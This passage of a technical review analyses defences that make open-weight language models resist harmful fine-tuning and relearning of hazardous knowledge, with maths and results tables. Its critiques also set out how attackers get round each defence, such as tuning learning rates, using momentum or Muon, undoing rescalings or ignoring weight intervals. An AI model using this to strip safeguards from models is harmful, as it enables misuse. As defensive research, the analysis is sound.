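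They call this the tamper resistance integral. Their published values lie between 0.145 and 0.358, so they must have divided by $T$.

Suppose two models have a constant capability of 0.6, and the safety of each drops suddenly from 0.74 to 0.37 during 500 steps of relearning. If one drops at step 50 and the other at step 400, the product of capability and safety is 0.22 for both at the end. Averaged over the run, the product is 0.24 for the first model and 0.40 for the second. Multiplying capability by safety at each step also prevents a model from scoring well by being capable early on and safe only after it has lost that capability.

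Dahlgren and Muhamed tested three existing defences, none of which penalises weight sensitivity, so their results don't bear directly on smoothing. An effect of the size found so far would also be hard to detect with their set-up. They used 100 questions per test, which gives each accuracy a standard error of 4 to 5 points, and a single learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, and they measured the model only every 100 steps. In the sweep by Rosati and colleagues, NPO with and without SAM had on average passed 60 per cent within 73 steps at every rate from $5\times10^{-6}$ up, so the whole difference between them would fall between the first two measurements.

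## Slowing harmful fine-tuning by changing its convergence rate

Relearning tests measure how many training steps a defence withstands. A developer can try to raise that number by releasing weights from which gradient descent reduces the harmful loss slowly. One method makes the harmful task badly conditioned, but not other tasks. Another, SpecDef, raises the curvature of the loss for every task. Both seem to conflict with Booster and SAM, which move the weights toward flat regions of the loss.

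### The best contraction factor

Suppose the harmful loss is quadratic, with curvatures between $\mu>0$ and $\lambda$. As a map on the weights, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta k$ in a direction with curvature $k$, so its contraction factor is the larger of $|1-\eta\mu|$ and $|1-\eta\lambda|$. Raising $\eta$ speeds up progress in the flattest direction but makes the steps overshoot in the steepest one, and above $2/\lambda$ each overshoot is larger than the last. The best rate makes the two factors equal in size, $1-\eta\mu=\eta\lambda-1$, so $\eta=2/(\lambda+\mu)$ and the contraction factor is

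$$\rho=\frac{\lambda-\mu}{\lambda+\mu}=\frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa+1},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\lambda}{\mu}.$$

Shrinking the distance a hundredfold takes $\ln 100/\ln(1/\rho)$ steps. This is about 23 steps for a condition number $\kappa$ of 10, where $\rho$ is 0.818, and about 2,300 for $\kappa=1000$, where $\rho$ is 0.998. For large $\kappa$ the attacker needs roughly $2.3\kappa$ steps, so doubling the condition number doubles the number of steps. Multiplying the whole loss by ten doesn't change the number of steps, because the attacker can divide the learning rate by ten.

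An attacker can converge faster than plain gradient descent by adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. This improves the best convergence factor to $(\sqrt\kappa-1)/(\sqrt\kappa+1)$, so at $\kappa=1000$ the hundredfold reduction takes roughly 73 steps.

The formula also describes the worst starting point and measures distance to the minimum, while an attacker cares about the loss. For example, if two directions have curvatures 1,000 and 1, and training starts at a distance of 1 from the minimum in each, the loss is $\tfrac12(1000+1)=500.5$. One step at $\eta=0.001$ removes the whole distance in the steep direction and almost none in the flat one. The loss falls to about 0.5, a reduction of 99.9 per cent, even though the condition number is 1,000. What remains to be learned in the flat direction may not matter to the attacker.

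Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, make a related objection to earlier work. The usual convergence theorem gives only an upper bound on the remaining distance, so a bound that falls slowly doesn't prove that training is slow. They argue that harmful training is reliably slow only if the condition number is high and the harmful gradients are small.

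### Worse conditioning for one task only

Model immunisation means changing a pretrained model before release so that it is hard to fine-tune on a chosen harmful task but not on others. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines this in terms of the condition number $\kappa$ for linear probing, a simple attack in which the attacker keeps the model's internal features fixed and trains only a new linear layer on top of them.

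Let the rows of $X$ be the inputs and let the model turn them into features $XA$, where $A$ is a square matrix. The attacker minimises $\|XAw-y\|^2$ over the new layer's weights $w$. Apart from a constant factor, the Hessian is

$$H(A)=A^\top K A,\qquad K=X^\top X.$$

The developer controls $A$. Compared with the raw inputs, an immunised model has a much larger condition number on the harmful task and one that is no larger on the original task. Its accuracy on the original task is about the same as before immunisation.

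Suppose $K$ is diagonal, with entries (1, 4) for the harmful task and (4, 1) for the original one. Both condition numbers are 4. If $A$ halves the first feature, the entries become (0.25, 4) and (1, 1), so the harmful condition number rises to 16 while the other falls to 1. This works because the two datasets vary most in different directions. If both had entries (1, 4), any rescaling of the features would change both condition numbers equally. An attacker can undo the protection by doubling the first feature, which returns both condition numbers to 4.

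For a matrix $S$ with rank $k$, smaller dimension $p$ and singular values $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_k$, the two regularisers are

$$\mathcal R_{\text{ill}}(S)=\frac{1}{\frac{1}{2k}\sum_i\sigma_i^2-\frac12\sigma_k^2},\qquad \mathcal R_{\text{well}}(S)=\frac12\sigma_1^2-\frac1{2p}\sum_i\sigma_i^2 .$$

Training adds two penalties to the ordinary loss. $\mathcal R_{\text{ill}}$ is applied to the harmful task's Hessian and is small when the smallest singular value lies far below the average. $\mathcal R_{\text{well}}$, which Nenov and colleagues published in 2024, is applied to the original task's Hessian and is small when the largest singular value lies close to the average.

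When the singular values are 3 and 1, $\mathcal R_{\text{ill}}$ is 0.5. A gradient step of size 1 on this term changes them to 3.375 and 0.875, which raises the condition number from 3 to 3.86. Zheng and colleagues prove that small enough steps always raise the condition number if the smallest singular value is unique, and that the matching step on $\mathcal R_{\text{well}}$ lowers it. In training, they multiply each regulariser's gradient by the inverse of its $K$, so that the guarantee still holds when the step changes $A$ rather than the Hessian. The guarantee covers each term alone, and they acknowledge that it may fail when the two regularisers and the ordinary loss act on the same features.

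The value of $\mathcal R_{\text{ill}}$ is also a poor measure of success. Doubling both singular values, to 6 and 2, cuts it from 0.5 to 0.125 but leaves the condition number $\kappa$ at 3. Judging success requires measuring $\kappa$ itself, as Zheng and colleagues did.

The linear experiments used house-price data with 79 input features, and pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST. The deep-network experiments started from two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT). The task treated as harmful was recognising either car models or the country where a photograph was taken. The table shows how many times larger each condition number became, compared with the raw inputs for the linear models and with the same network before immunisation for the deep ones.

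| model and harmful task | harmful task's $\kappa$ | original task's $\kappa$ | original accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear, house prices | × 18.9 | × 0.05 | – |
| linear, MNIST digits | × 6.3 | × 0.15 | – |
| ResNet18, cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 68.2%, 62.4% |
| ResNet18, countries | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 68.2%, 65.0% |
| ViT, cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 81.8%, 82.8% |
| ViT, countries | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 81.8%, 83.2% |

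The paper's headline measure divides the first ratio by the second, which gives 356 for house prices. The two tasks contribute equally to that number, because the harmful task's condition number rose about 19-fold and the original task's fell about 19-fold. But the attacker's difficulty depends only on the first ratio, which for ResNet18 suggests that tuned gradient descent on the car task would need two or three times as many steps. The second regulariser matters because with $\mathcal R_{\text{ill}}$ alone, the house-price ratios were 90 and 72, so the original task became almost as badly conditioned as the harmful one.

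The probing results matched these numbers in direction. On house prices, Zheng and colleagues chose the best step size at every iteration, because an arbitrary one would hide the effect of $\kappa$. Convergence slowed on the harmful task and sped up on the original one. During probing on the car task, the immunised networks had the lowest accuracy of the versions tested.

The experiments are small compared with harmful fine-tuning of a language model. The developers changed only the last two convolutional blocks of the ResNet18 and the last block of the ViT, and the attacker trained only one linear layer. For the deep networks, they estimated the condition numbers from groups of 100 images. A ResNet18 has 512 features, so a group of 100 can reveal at most 100 of the 512 curvatures and can easily miss the flattest directions.

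Nguyen and colleagues adapted the method to Llama-2-7B and fine-tuned the resulting model on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. Averaged over three tasks, 35 per cent of its answers to harmful prompts were harmful afterwards, compared with 32 per cent after plain refusal training. They adapted a rival method themselves, so a better adaptation may exist. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four immunisation methods, including this one, on image models. The methods' protection weakened substantially when the fine-tuning differed from what the developer had assumed.

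### Raising the curvature of every task

Rosati and colleagues' SpecDef (spectral deformation) raises the largest curvature of the loss so much that any learning rate high enough for the model to learn also makes training diverge. The method does not try to distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones.

To do this they need a way to control curvature without computing the Hessian of a model with billions of weights. A network of three numbers shows the idea. If $f=w_3w_2w_1x$, then

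$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_3\,\partial w_1}=w_2x,$$

so a large middle weight produces a large second derivative with respect to the two weights around it. In a real network, many blocks of the Hessian have the form $ABC$, where $B$ is one layer's weight matrix and $A$ and $C$ depend on the rest of the network and the data. The largest singular value of a matrix is never smaller than that of one of its blocks. Rosati and colleagues use this to prove that

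$$\sigma_1(H)\;\ge\;a\,c\,q_1q_2\,\sigma_1(B),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss, $a$ is any singular value of $A$ and $c$ is any singular value of $C$. The factors $q_1$ and $q_2$ are cosines that measure how well the strongest directions of $B$ line up with those of its neighbours. If they are perpendicular, a cosine is zero and the bound says nothing, however large $\sigma_1(B)$ may be. This is why SpecDef raises several singular values in several layers, which makes it more likely that at least one of them lines up.

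Simply enlarging a weight matrix would ruin the model, so a second matrix has to cancel the change. The method runs once, before release:

1. Choose a few weight matrices and factorise each as $W=U\Sigma V^\top$.
2. Multiply the $k$ largest singular values in $\Sigma$ by a large number $\alpha$. Call the result $\tilde\Sigma$ and the new matrix $\tilde W=U\tilde\Sigma V^\top$.
3. Insert a compensating layer $C=U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top$ directly after $\tilde W$, with nothing nonlinear between them.

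Since $C\tilde W=W$, every output stays the same. If $W$ has singular values 3 and 1 and $\alpha=1000$, then $\tilde W$ has singular values 3,000 and 1, and the compensating layer multiplies the first direction by 0.001. This is the same rescaling that takes the two-weight network from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), but applied to chosen directions of a large matrix. In the two-weight case, the largest curvature grows with the square of the multiplier, faster than the bound guarantees.

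In most experiments, Rosati and colleagues changed the 25 largest singular values in five randomly chosen layers. Even with $\alpha$ set to a billion, scores on four general tests moved by at most one point. Changing ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, took under 15 seconds because the method requires no training.

An attacker can compensate for high curvature by lowering the learning rate, so SpecDef relies on there being a minimum rate below which training has no effect. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models fail to learn at rates below $10^{-6}$, and suggest starting with $\alpha = 10^6$, the reciprocal of that rate. The minimum depends partly on rounding, and therefore on the training software as well as the model.

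The paper's theory also gives weaker support for the word "provably" than it seems to. For a convex loss whose curvature never exceeds $L$, the best first-order method needs at most about $\sqrt{2Ld^2/\epsilon}$ steps to come within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, where $d$ is the starting distance from the minimum. Raising $L$ a hundredfold raises this upper bound tenfold. Some losses do need about that many steps, but the theorem doesn't show that a language model's harmful loss is one of them.

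### What happened when SpecDef models were trained

For the relearning test, Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a Llama-3.1-8B model in which another method, ELM, had suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology. As before, each entry gives the average number of steps until the model answered over 60 per cent of the WMDP questions correctly or broke down, with its accuracy at that point in brackets. The model's initial accuracy was 20.4 per cent.

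| multiplier $\alpha$ | $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $8\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 120 (61.6%) | 33 (64.4%) | 26 (63.7%) | 26 (65.8%) | 33 (65.1%) |
| 1,000 | 176 (42.4%) | 26 (27.8%) | 20 (26.7%) | 16 (24.3%) | 10 (21.8%) |
| 10,000 | 13 (20.4%) | 10 (22.4%) | 10 (21.6%) | 10 (21.7%) | 10 (19.0%) |
| 10,000, run for the comparison with other defences | 10 (19.5%) | 10 (17.1%) | 10 (17.6%) | 10 (19.1%) | 10 (19.5%) |

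At $\alpha=10{,}000$ every run diverged, meaning that perplexity doubled, and accuracy never got above chance, so the small numbers in the lower rows don't mean that the model relearned in ten steps. Every other defence in the comparison that was tested at all five rates failed at some of them. At $\alpha=1000$ every run also diverged, except at the lowest rate, where only some did.

Harmful fine-tuning was harder to stop. Without SpecDef, training Llama-3.1-8B on harmful BeaverTails answers at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ took 293 steps to reach a harmfulness of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. With SpecDef's multiplier $\alpha$ set to 1000, it took 33 steps to reach 0.67. With $\alpha=10{,}000$, the runs ended after 13 steps at an average of 0.62, and only some of them had diverged. Of the multipliers tested, only $\alpha=1{,}000{,}000$ made every run diverge at every learning rate, and harmfulness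 then stayed below 0.05.

A multiplier that is too small can therefore help the attacker considerably. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern when trained with LoRA at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. The unchanged model reached the target score in 580 steps. At $\alpha=1000$ the runs ended after 16 steps with an average score above the target, though at least one had diverged. At $\alpha=10{,}000$ all the runs diverged. Rosati and colleagues expected this because steeper directions also have larger gradients, which speed up training while it remains stable. They intend SpecDef to be used only with multipliers large enough to cause divergence. A developer would have to find that threshold for each model and probably for each kind of harmful data, since a multiplier of 10,000 was large enough when the model was relearning biology but too small when it was trained on harmful answers.

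They also tried three optimisers that adapt to curvature or to the geometry of the weight matrices, which might make them work better in steep directions. Muon worked best. With Muon at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, the model relearned the biology in 316 steps without SpecDef and in 140 with $\alpha=1000$, but all runs diverged at $\alpha=100{,}000$. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, LoRA fine-tuning restored nudity to 119 of 205 test images when the model had no extra protection, and to none with SpecDef at $\alpha=10{,}000$.

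SpecDef blocks training on any data, including fine-tuning for harmless purposes, and being able to adapt a model is a main reason for wanting its weights. Rosati and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that later work might limit the effect to particular data, as condition-number immunisation tries to do.

They also prove that a sufficiently informed person can restore fast training using resources that grow only linearly with the size of the model, and they argue that this limit applies to a broad class of methods that control the convergence rate. They therefore distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from security, where someone is. SpecDef can prevent a user from removing refusals by accident, but it only increases the resources needed by an informed attacker with a moderate budget and doesn't make the behaviour tamper-resistant.

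### Flattening or steepening

Booster and SAM lower slopes, while SpecDef raises curvature. Rosati and colleagues argue that a flatter loss just lets the attacker raise the learning rate. A quadratic harmful loss with two directions can show when this is true. The attacker has to move along the first direction. The second is steep, and the loss is already at its minimum along it. The steep direction still limits the learning rate, because any small error along it grows if the rate is too high. In this example, the attacker sets the learning rate to one divided by the largest curvature.

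| change to the loss | curvature along the attack | other curvature | learning rate | steps for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 459 |
| flatten both directions | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 459 |
| flatten only the attack direction | 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 | 4,603 |
| steepen only the other direction | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 4,603 |
| steepen only the attack direction | 10 | 100 | 0.01 | 44 |

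As Rosati and colleagues say, flattening every direction doesn't slow an attacker who tunes the learning rate. Flattening only the attack direction works as well as steepening the other one, since both raise the condition number from 100 to 1,000. So on a quadratic loss, the two strategies don't conflict as long as each acts in the right direction. The last row may explain why small SpecDef multipliers sped up harmful training. They may have steepened directions that the attack could use, but not enough to make training unstable.

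The result in the second row also depends on who sets the learning rate. If a company runs the fine-tuning and always uses a rate of 0.01, flattening both directions lengthens the attack from 459 steps to 4,603. Booster was designed for that situation.

The methods differ in what they change and where:

| method | what it changes | where |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | lowers the slope of the harmful loss | along that loss's own gradient, near the released weights |
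| SAM in unlearning | lowers the forget loss at nearby weights, and with it the slope | along the forget loss's gradient |
| Zheng and colleagues | raises the harmful task's condition number and lowers the original task's | in the weights of a new final layer |
| SpecDef | raises the largest curvature for every task | in directions tied to the enlarged singular values |

Booster and SAM act along one gradient and include no term that lowers the largest curvature, so they are closer to the third row of the worked example than to the second. Even if they did flatten the harmful loss in every direction, an attacker who wants a useful model could not raise the learning rate freely, because the curvature of the ordinary prediction loss limits how high the rate can go before it damages the model's general abilities.

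Rosati and colleagues concede much of this. They dismiss uniform flattening, but allow that reducing curvature more selectively, depending on how the singular vectors of neighbouring layers line up, might give some resistance. In an appendix, they apply the idea to RepNoise, RMU, TAR, GradDiff and the versions of NPO, though not to Booster. The singular values of these models' weights were almost the same as the base model's, so none of the defences had raised curvature in the way SpecDef does. The defended models' gradients were often larger than the base model's at first. In runs where RepNoise, NPO and GradDiff resisted harmful fine-tuning, the gradients then became small and the loss stopped changing. Rosati and colleagues think the harmful loss had become flat in the directions that training needed, while steepness in other directions prevented a higher learning rate.

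This reading is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the singular values of the weights are not the curvatures of the harmful loss. The flatness was also easy to undo. In a setting where NPO had resisted relearning for 510 steps both with and without SAM, a moderate increase in curvature let relearning succeed after 70 steps with SAM and 73 without. Selective flattening is possible in principle, but SAM doesn't seem to have produced a lasting form of it.

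### Doing both at once

Nguyen and colleagues combine the two strategies in a method named BECON. It minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}+\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{plateau}}+\lambda_2\min_k\|g_k\|^2-\lambda_3\max_k\|g_k\|^2 .$$

The plateau term is almost the same as Booster's penalty, which is the drop in harmful loss after one simulated harmful step, but it gives more weight to examples whose loss changes most. The last two terms stand in for the condition number. At each step, the method splits a batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes the average gradient $g_k$ of each. These gradients give a rough estimate of the Hessian. The longest gradient gives a lower bound on the estimate's largest singular value, and the shortest gives an upper bound on its smallest nonzero singular value. If their squared lengths are 4 and 1, the estimated condition number is at least 4. The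 method computes the gradient of each squared length with a backward finite difference, so it never needs the Hessian itself.

The last term partly opposes the plateau term because it rewards a large gradient on one group of harmful examples, while the plateau term is meant to remove large harmful gradients. Both terms can be satisfied if the large gradient points in a direction that doesn't help the attacker, but the objective doesn't require this. The estimate also covers only as many directions as there are groups in the batch.

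The supporting theorem gives a lower bound on the harmful loss that remains after $t$ steps. The bound is higher when $\kappa$ is large and the gradients along the attack are small. The theorem assumes full-batch gradient descent on a loss that curves upwards in every direction, which a language model's loss does not. It also assumes small gradients at every step of the attack, but the plateau term reduces them only at the start.

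The table compares the parts using harmful scores for Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 20 per cent of them harmful.

| method | SST2 | news | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain refusal training | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| method of Zheng and colleagues, adapted | 38.6 | 38.0 | 27.8 |
| Booster | 14.3 | 15.9 | 9.1 |
| BECON, plateau term only | 13.1 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| BECON, condition-number terms only | 12.5 | 13.6 | 20.1 |
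| BECON | 11.2 | 13.6 | 3.7 |

The GSM8K column supports the claim that both parts are necessary, although another table in the paper gives 10.4 instead of 8.9 for the plateau term alone. The other two columns give it little support. On news classification, the condition-number terms did as well alone as with the plateau term. On GSM8K with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, they did better alone, scoring 3.1 compared with 4.8 for the combination. Nguyen and colleagues checked that the terms change curvature as intended, but only for one LoRA module in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. In that module, the largest singular value rose and the smallest fell.

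Adding BECON to NPO also slowed relearning. After relearning on 60 examples, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was 36 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for NPO alone. This was only 15 updates of four examples each, so the delay may have been fairly short. There was also no comparison with SAM.

A high condition number should be most useful against an attacker who controls the learning rate and the length of training, because flatness alone is weakest there. Nguyen and colleagues tested this case by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on harmful examples only. The harmful scores, from a single run each, rose with the number of passes over the data:

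| method | 5 passes | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 1.4 | 2.6 | 24.3 | 48.8 | 51.9 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

Booster and BECON also responded almost identically to a higher learning rate. Raising it from $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ took Booster from 1.4 to 34.5 and BECON from 1.0 to 34.3. BECON's main addition to Booster is its condition-number terms, which had no visible effect in the setting where the theory predicts they should matter most. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

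## What a local bound guarantees and how fine-tuning can leave it behind

A bound on the alignment loss gives a guarantee for every set of weights within some distance of the trained ones, whatever data or optimiser produced them. Slowing harmful fine-tuning gives no guarantee about the final model. Such bounds are easy to prove, but they are useful only if the distance is large enough for real fine-tuning and something keeps the weights within it.

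### The distance bound

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse fine-tuning that must keep the weights $\theta$ within a distance $r$ of the aligned weights $\theta_0$. They assume that some constant $L$ satisfies

$$|\mathcal L_{\text{align}}(\theta)-\mathcal L_{\text{align}}(\theta_0)|\le L\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|\quad\text{whenever }\|\theta-\theta_0\|\le r.$$

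The alignment loss can then rise by at most $Lr$. If $L=2$ and $r=0.05$, the limit is 0.1.

A small rise in the average loss can hide a serious failure. If the loss rises by 0.1, every refusal may have become about 10 per cent less likely, or 99 refusals in a hundred may be unchanged while the remaining one has become 22,000 times less likely. The bound allows both cases, and it applies only to prompts like those used to compute the loss.

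The constant $L$ also depends on the distance $r$ it has to cover. At a minimum of the alignment loss with a largest curvature of 100, the worst rise within distance $r$ is about $50r^2$, so the smallest valid $L$ is $50r$, which is 0.5 for $r=0.01$ and 5 for $r=0.1$. A developer who estimated $L$ within 0.01 and then used it for a distance of 0.1 would predict a rise of at most 0.05, but the worst case is 0.5.

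Chen, Shen and colleagues also ask how much the model can learn under such a limit. Let $g$ be the gradient of the new task's loss at $\theta_0$, and let $M$ bound that loss's curvature. A step of length $r$ straight down the gradient lowers the task loss by at least

$$r\,\|g\|-\tfrac12 M r^2 .$$

The guaranteed improvement is largest at $r=\|g\|/M$, where it equals $\|g\|^2/(2M)$. The paper's theorem gives this maximum but omits a condition its proof requires, that $r$ be at least $\|g\|/M$. With $\|g\|=2$ and $M=100$, a distance of $r=0.02$ guarantees an improvement of 0.02, and $r=0.002$ guarantees 0.0038. This tenfold reduction in $r$ keeps about a fifth of the guaranteed improvement and lowers the limit on the alignment loss at least tenfold.

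For their test, they trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a set of general instructions with answers from GPT-4, and treated the loss on Orca as the alignment loss. They then trained LoRA matrices on other datasets. Instead of fixing $r$, they added a penalty proportional to $\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$. A stronger penalty kept the Orca loss lower, as the theory predicts. Mixing alignment examples into the new data let the model learn more of the new task than the distance penalty did. Orca consists of tasks such as summaries and reasoning problems, so the experiment does not test refusals. They also did not estimate $L$, so we can't tell whether $Lr$ was close to the actual rise in Orca loss.

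### Whoever fine-tunes the model chooses the distance

A developer can publish $\theta_0$ and a value of $L$, but $r$ depends on how someone else later fine-tunes the model. In the analysis above, the person fine-tuning accepts the limit on $r$ because they want to keep the old behaviour.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, give an example of such cooperation. They train a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests and want it to keep its mathematical ability, so they use anchored weight decay, which pulls the weights back towards the starting point $\theta_0$ at every step. Measured from that point, the weights after one step are

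$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_0=(1-\alpha\lambda)\,(\theta_t-\theta_0)+\alpha s_t.$$

Here $s_t$ is the update direction, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the pull towards the old weights. If $s_t$ is never longer than $G$ and $\alpha\lambda\le1$, the distance $d_t$ from the old weights satisfies $d_{t+1}\le(1-\alpha\lambda)d_t+\alpha G$, so it never exceeds $G/\lambda$. With $G=1$ and $\lambda=10$, the weights stay within 0.1 of their old values however long training lasts. The pull acts as a contraction with factor $1-\alpha\lambda$.

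This gives a value for $r$, but bounding the loss of an ability also requires an $L$ for that ability. In a case study on VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, the full method reduced unsafe output and kept most of the model's mathematical accuracy. Latif and colleagues also ran a version with $\lambda=0$ for comparison, and an attacker can change $\lambda$ too.

The distance that fine-tuning needs also depends on the model's sensitivity. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, study how far outputs must change on other inputs when gradient descent fits a few new examples. Take a linear model $f=\theta\cdot x$ and one example $x_1$ whose output has to change by $e$. The shortest weight change that achieves this is $e\,x_1/\|x_1\|^2$, and gradient descent finds it. On any other input $x$, the output then changes by

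$$e\,\frac{x\cdot x_1}{\|x_1\|^2}.$$

If the two inputs have the same length and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.1, the other output changes by $0.1e$. Making every input ten times as long reduces the weight change to a tenth but leaves the change in the other output the same. A small weight change is therefore not evidence that other behaviour has survived.

For a general network, the parameter Jacobians play the part of the inputs. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the typical output change on other inputs is at least some constant times

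$$\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,\|r_0\|,$$

where $r_0$ collects the errors that training has to correct and $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian on the new examples. To find $\gamma$, one considers only the weight directions that the new examples' Jacobians span, and takes the weakest response of the other outputs to a weight change of length 1.

To tighten the bound, a Lipschitz penalty has to make the outputs on harmful prompts less sensitive to weight changes relative to the outputs that fine-tuning is meant to change. If a penalty divided every Jacobian by ten, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ would both fall tenfold, so their ratio and the bound would stay the same. The weights would move ten times as far to fit the new data.

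The theorem assumes squared error, few examples and corrections small enough that the Jacobians barely change during training. The bound becomes less informative as the number of examples grows, because $\gamma$ is the weakest response. The experiments used linear models and simple non-linear ones, so the bound's relevance to refusals in language models is still a conjecture.

### Certified regions of weights

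A distance bound limits weight changes equally in every direction. Some weights can change a lot without doing harm, so a region with a different shape might leave more room for learning. In *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues compute such a region, which they call a locally invariant domain, and prove that a chosen requirement, such as at least 80 per cent accuracy on an earlier task, holds everywhere inside it.

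In practice the region is a box, with an interval for each weight:

1. Give every weight an interval that contains its present value.
2. For each test example, pass these intervals through the network to get a lower and an upper limit on every class score. Count the example as correct only if the lower limit for the right class is above the upper limits for all the others.
3. Widen the intervals by gradient steps, with a penalty that grows whenever worst-case performance falls below the requirement.
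4. During later training, move any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest end.

For example, the two-weight network $f=w_2w_1x$ gives the right answer at $x=1$ if its output exceeds the rival class's fixed score of 0.8. If both weights lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the output lies between 0.81 and 1.21, so every network in that range gives the right answer. If the weights can range from 0.85 to 1.15, the output's lower limit drops to 0.72, which is below the rival's score, so the proof fails.

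Accuracy changes in jumps, so the method cannot use its gradient to widen the box. It uses the worst-case probability of the right class instead, then checks accuracy at the end. Passing intervals through the network takes at most four times the computation of an ordinary forward pass. The calculation covers every point in the box, whereas Evans and Tanner estimate the parameter Lipschitz constant at a single point.

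The limits are often too pessimistic because they don't account for how scores vary together. Suppose that a hidden value $h$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and that the two class scores are $2h$ and $h$. The higher score leads by $h$, which is at least 0.9. Interval arithmetic gives a lead of only $1.8-1.1=0.7$, because it subtracts the largest value of the lower score from the smallest value of the higher one. These underestimates accumulate from layer to layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may be able to change very little as a result.

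A proof on test examples also has to extend to new ones. For a score between 0 and 1, they use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a safety margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

for $N$ examples and a failure probability of $\beta$. With 1,000 examples and $\beta=0.05$, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a promise of 80 per cent accuracy needs a worst case of at least 83.9 per cent on the test examples. With 10,000 examples the margin falls to 1.2 points. The calculation is valid only if those examples played no part in choosing the box.

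The experiments used small sets of trainable weights. For handwritten digits, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a whole network, but it had only two small convolutional layers and one dense layer. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet18 on the first task and then changed only the classifier on top. For text, they froze five language-embedding models and certified a linear layer that detects hate speech from their outputs. The text case is the easiest because the score limits on each example are exact when the inputs are fixed and each class has separate weights.

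Within these limits, the method was competitive with standard ways of preventing a network from forgetting earlier tasks, and it also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. A full run on two successive digit tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

Without further constraints, the optimisation widened the intervals of weights that hardly mattered and kept the important ones nearly fixed, so the largest box was not the most useful one. In one digit experiment, the network reached only 20 per cent accuracy on its second task. Freezing 82.5 per cent of the weights, chosen using sample data from that task, raised accuracy to 73 per cent. Without such data, the best result was 39 per cent. The developer therefore needs some idea of what later users will want to teach the model.

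The guarantee also requires everyone who trains the model to apply step 4. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can enforce this on every customer, and the guarantee then holds even if a customer uploads harmful data. Someone who has downloaded the weights can skip the step, but anyone who receives a modified copy could still check, without running the model, whether all its weights lie inside the published intervals. If any weight lies outside its interval, the guarantee no longer applies, though the behaviour may remain.

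### Wide basins and short guarantees

Adding random noise to the weights gives another kind of guarantee, which works for networks of any depth. *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models of about 7 and 8 billion parameters. The paper appears to be an earlier version of *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, so the two are not independent evidence.

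They moved the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model of similar size along random directions, and tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusals. Each ability stayed almost level inside a basin and collapsed outside it, as refusals had in the tests by Peng and colleagues. In Llama and Qwen, the basin for refusals was as wide as the one for general knowledge, and the basin for coding was narrower. Mistral's basin for refusals was much narrower than its basin for general knowledge. Along the worst direction, every ability collapsed almost at once, as in the later version.

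The guarantee comes from averaging over the noise. Let $p$ be the model's average score, between 0 and 1, when every weight has independent Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance $d$ in any direction, the average score of the noisy fine-tuned model is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The reason is that a shift much shorter than $\sigma$ hardly changes the distribution of the noisy weights. The two sets of noisy models are then almost the same, and so are their average scores. It also follows that the average score has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$ in the weights, however sensitive the original network is.

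For refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, Chen, Dong and colleagues found that adding noise of size 0.003 to each weight left the average score at 0.9 or above. With $p=0.9$, the guaranteed score is 0.83 after a weight change of total length 0.001, 0.61 after 0.003 and only 0.02 after 0.01. Across 7 billion weights, the noise itself has a total length of about 250. The score therefore stays high under random changes of that length, while the guarantee for arbitrary changes is almost gone at 0.01. This is because the noise moves the weights only about 0.003 along any given direction, while fine-tuning can move them entirely along a single direction.

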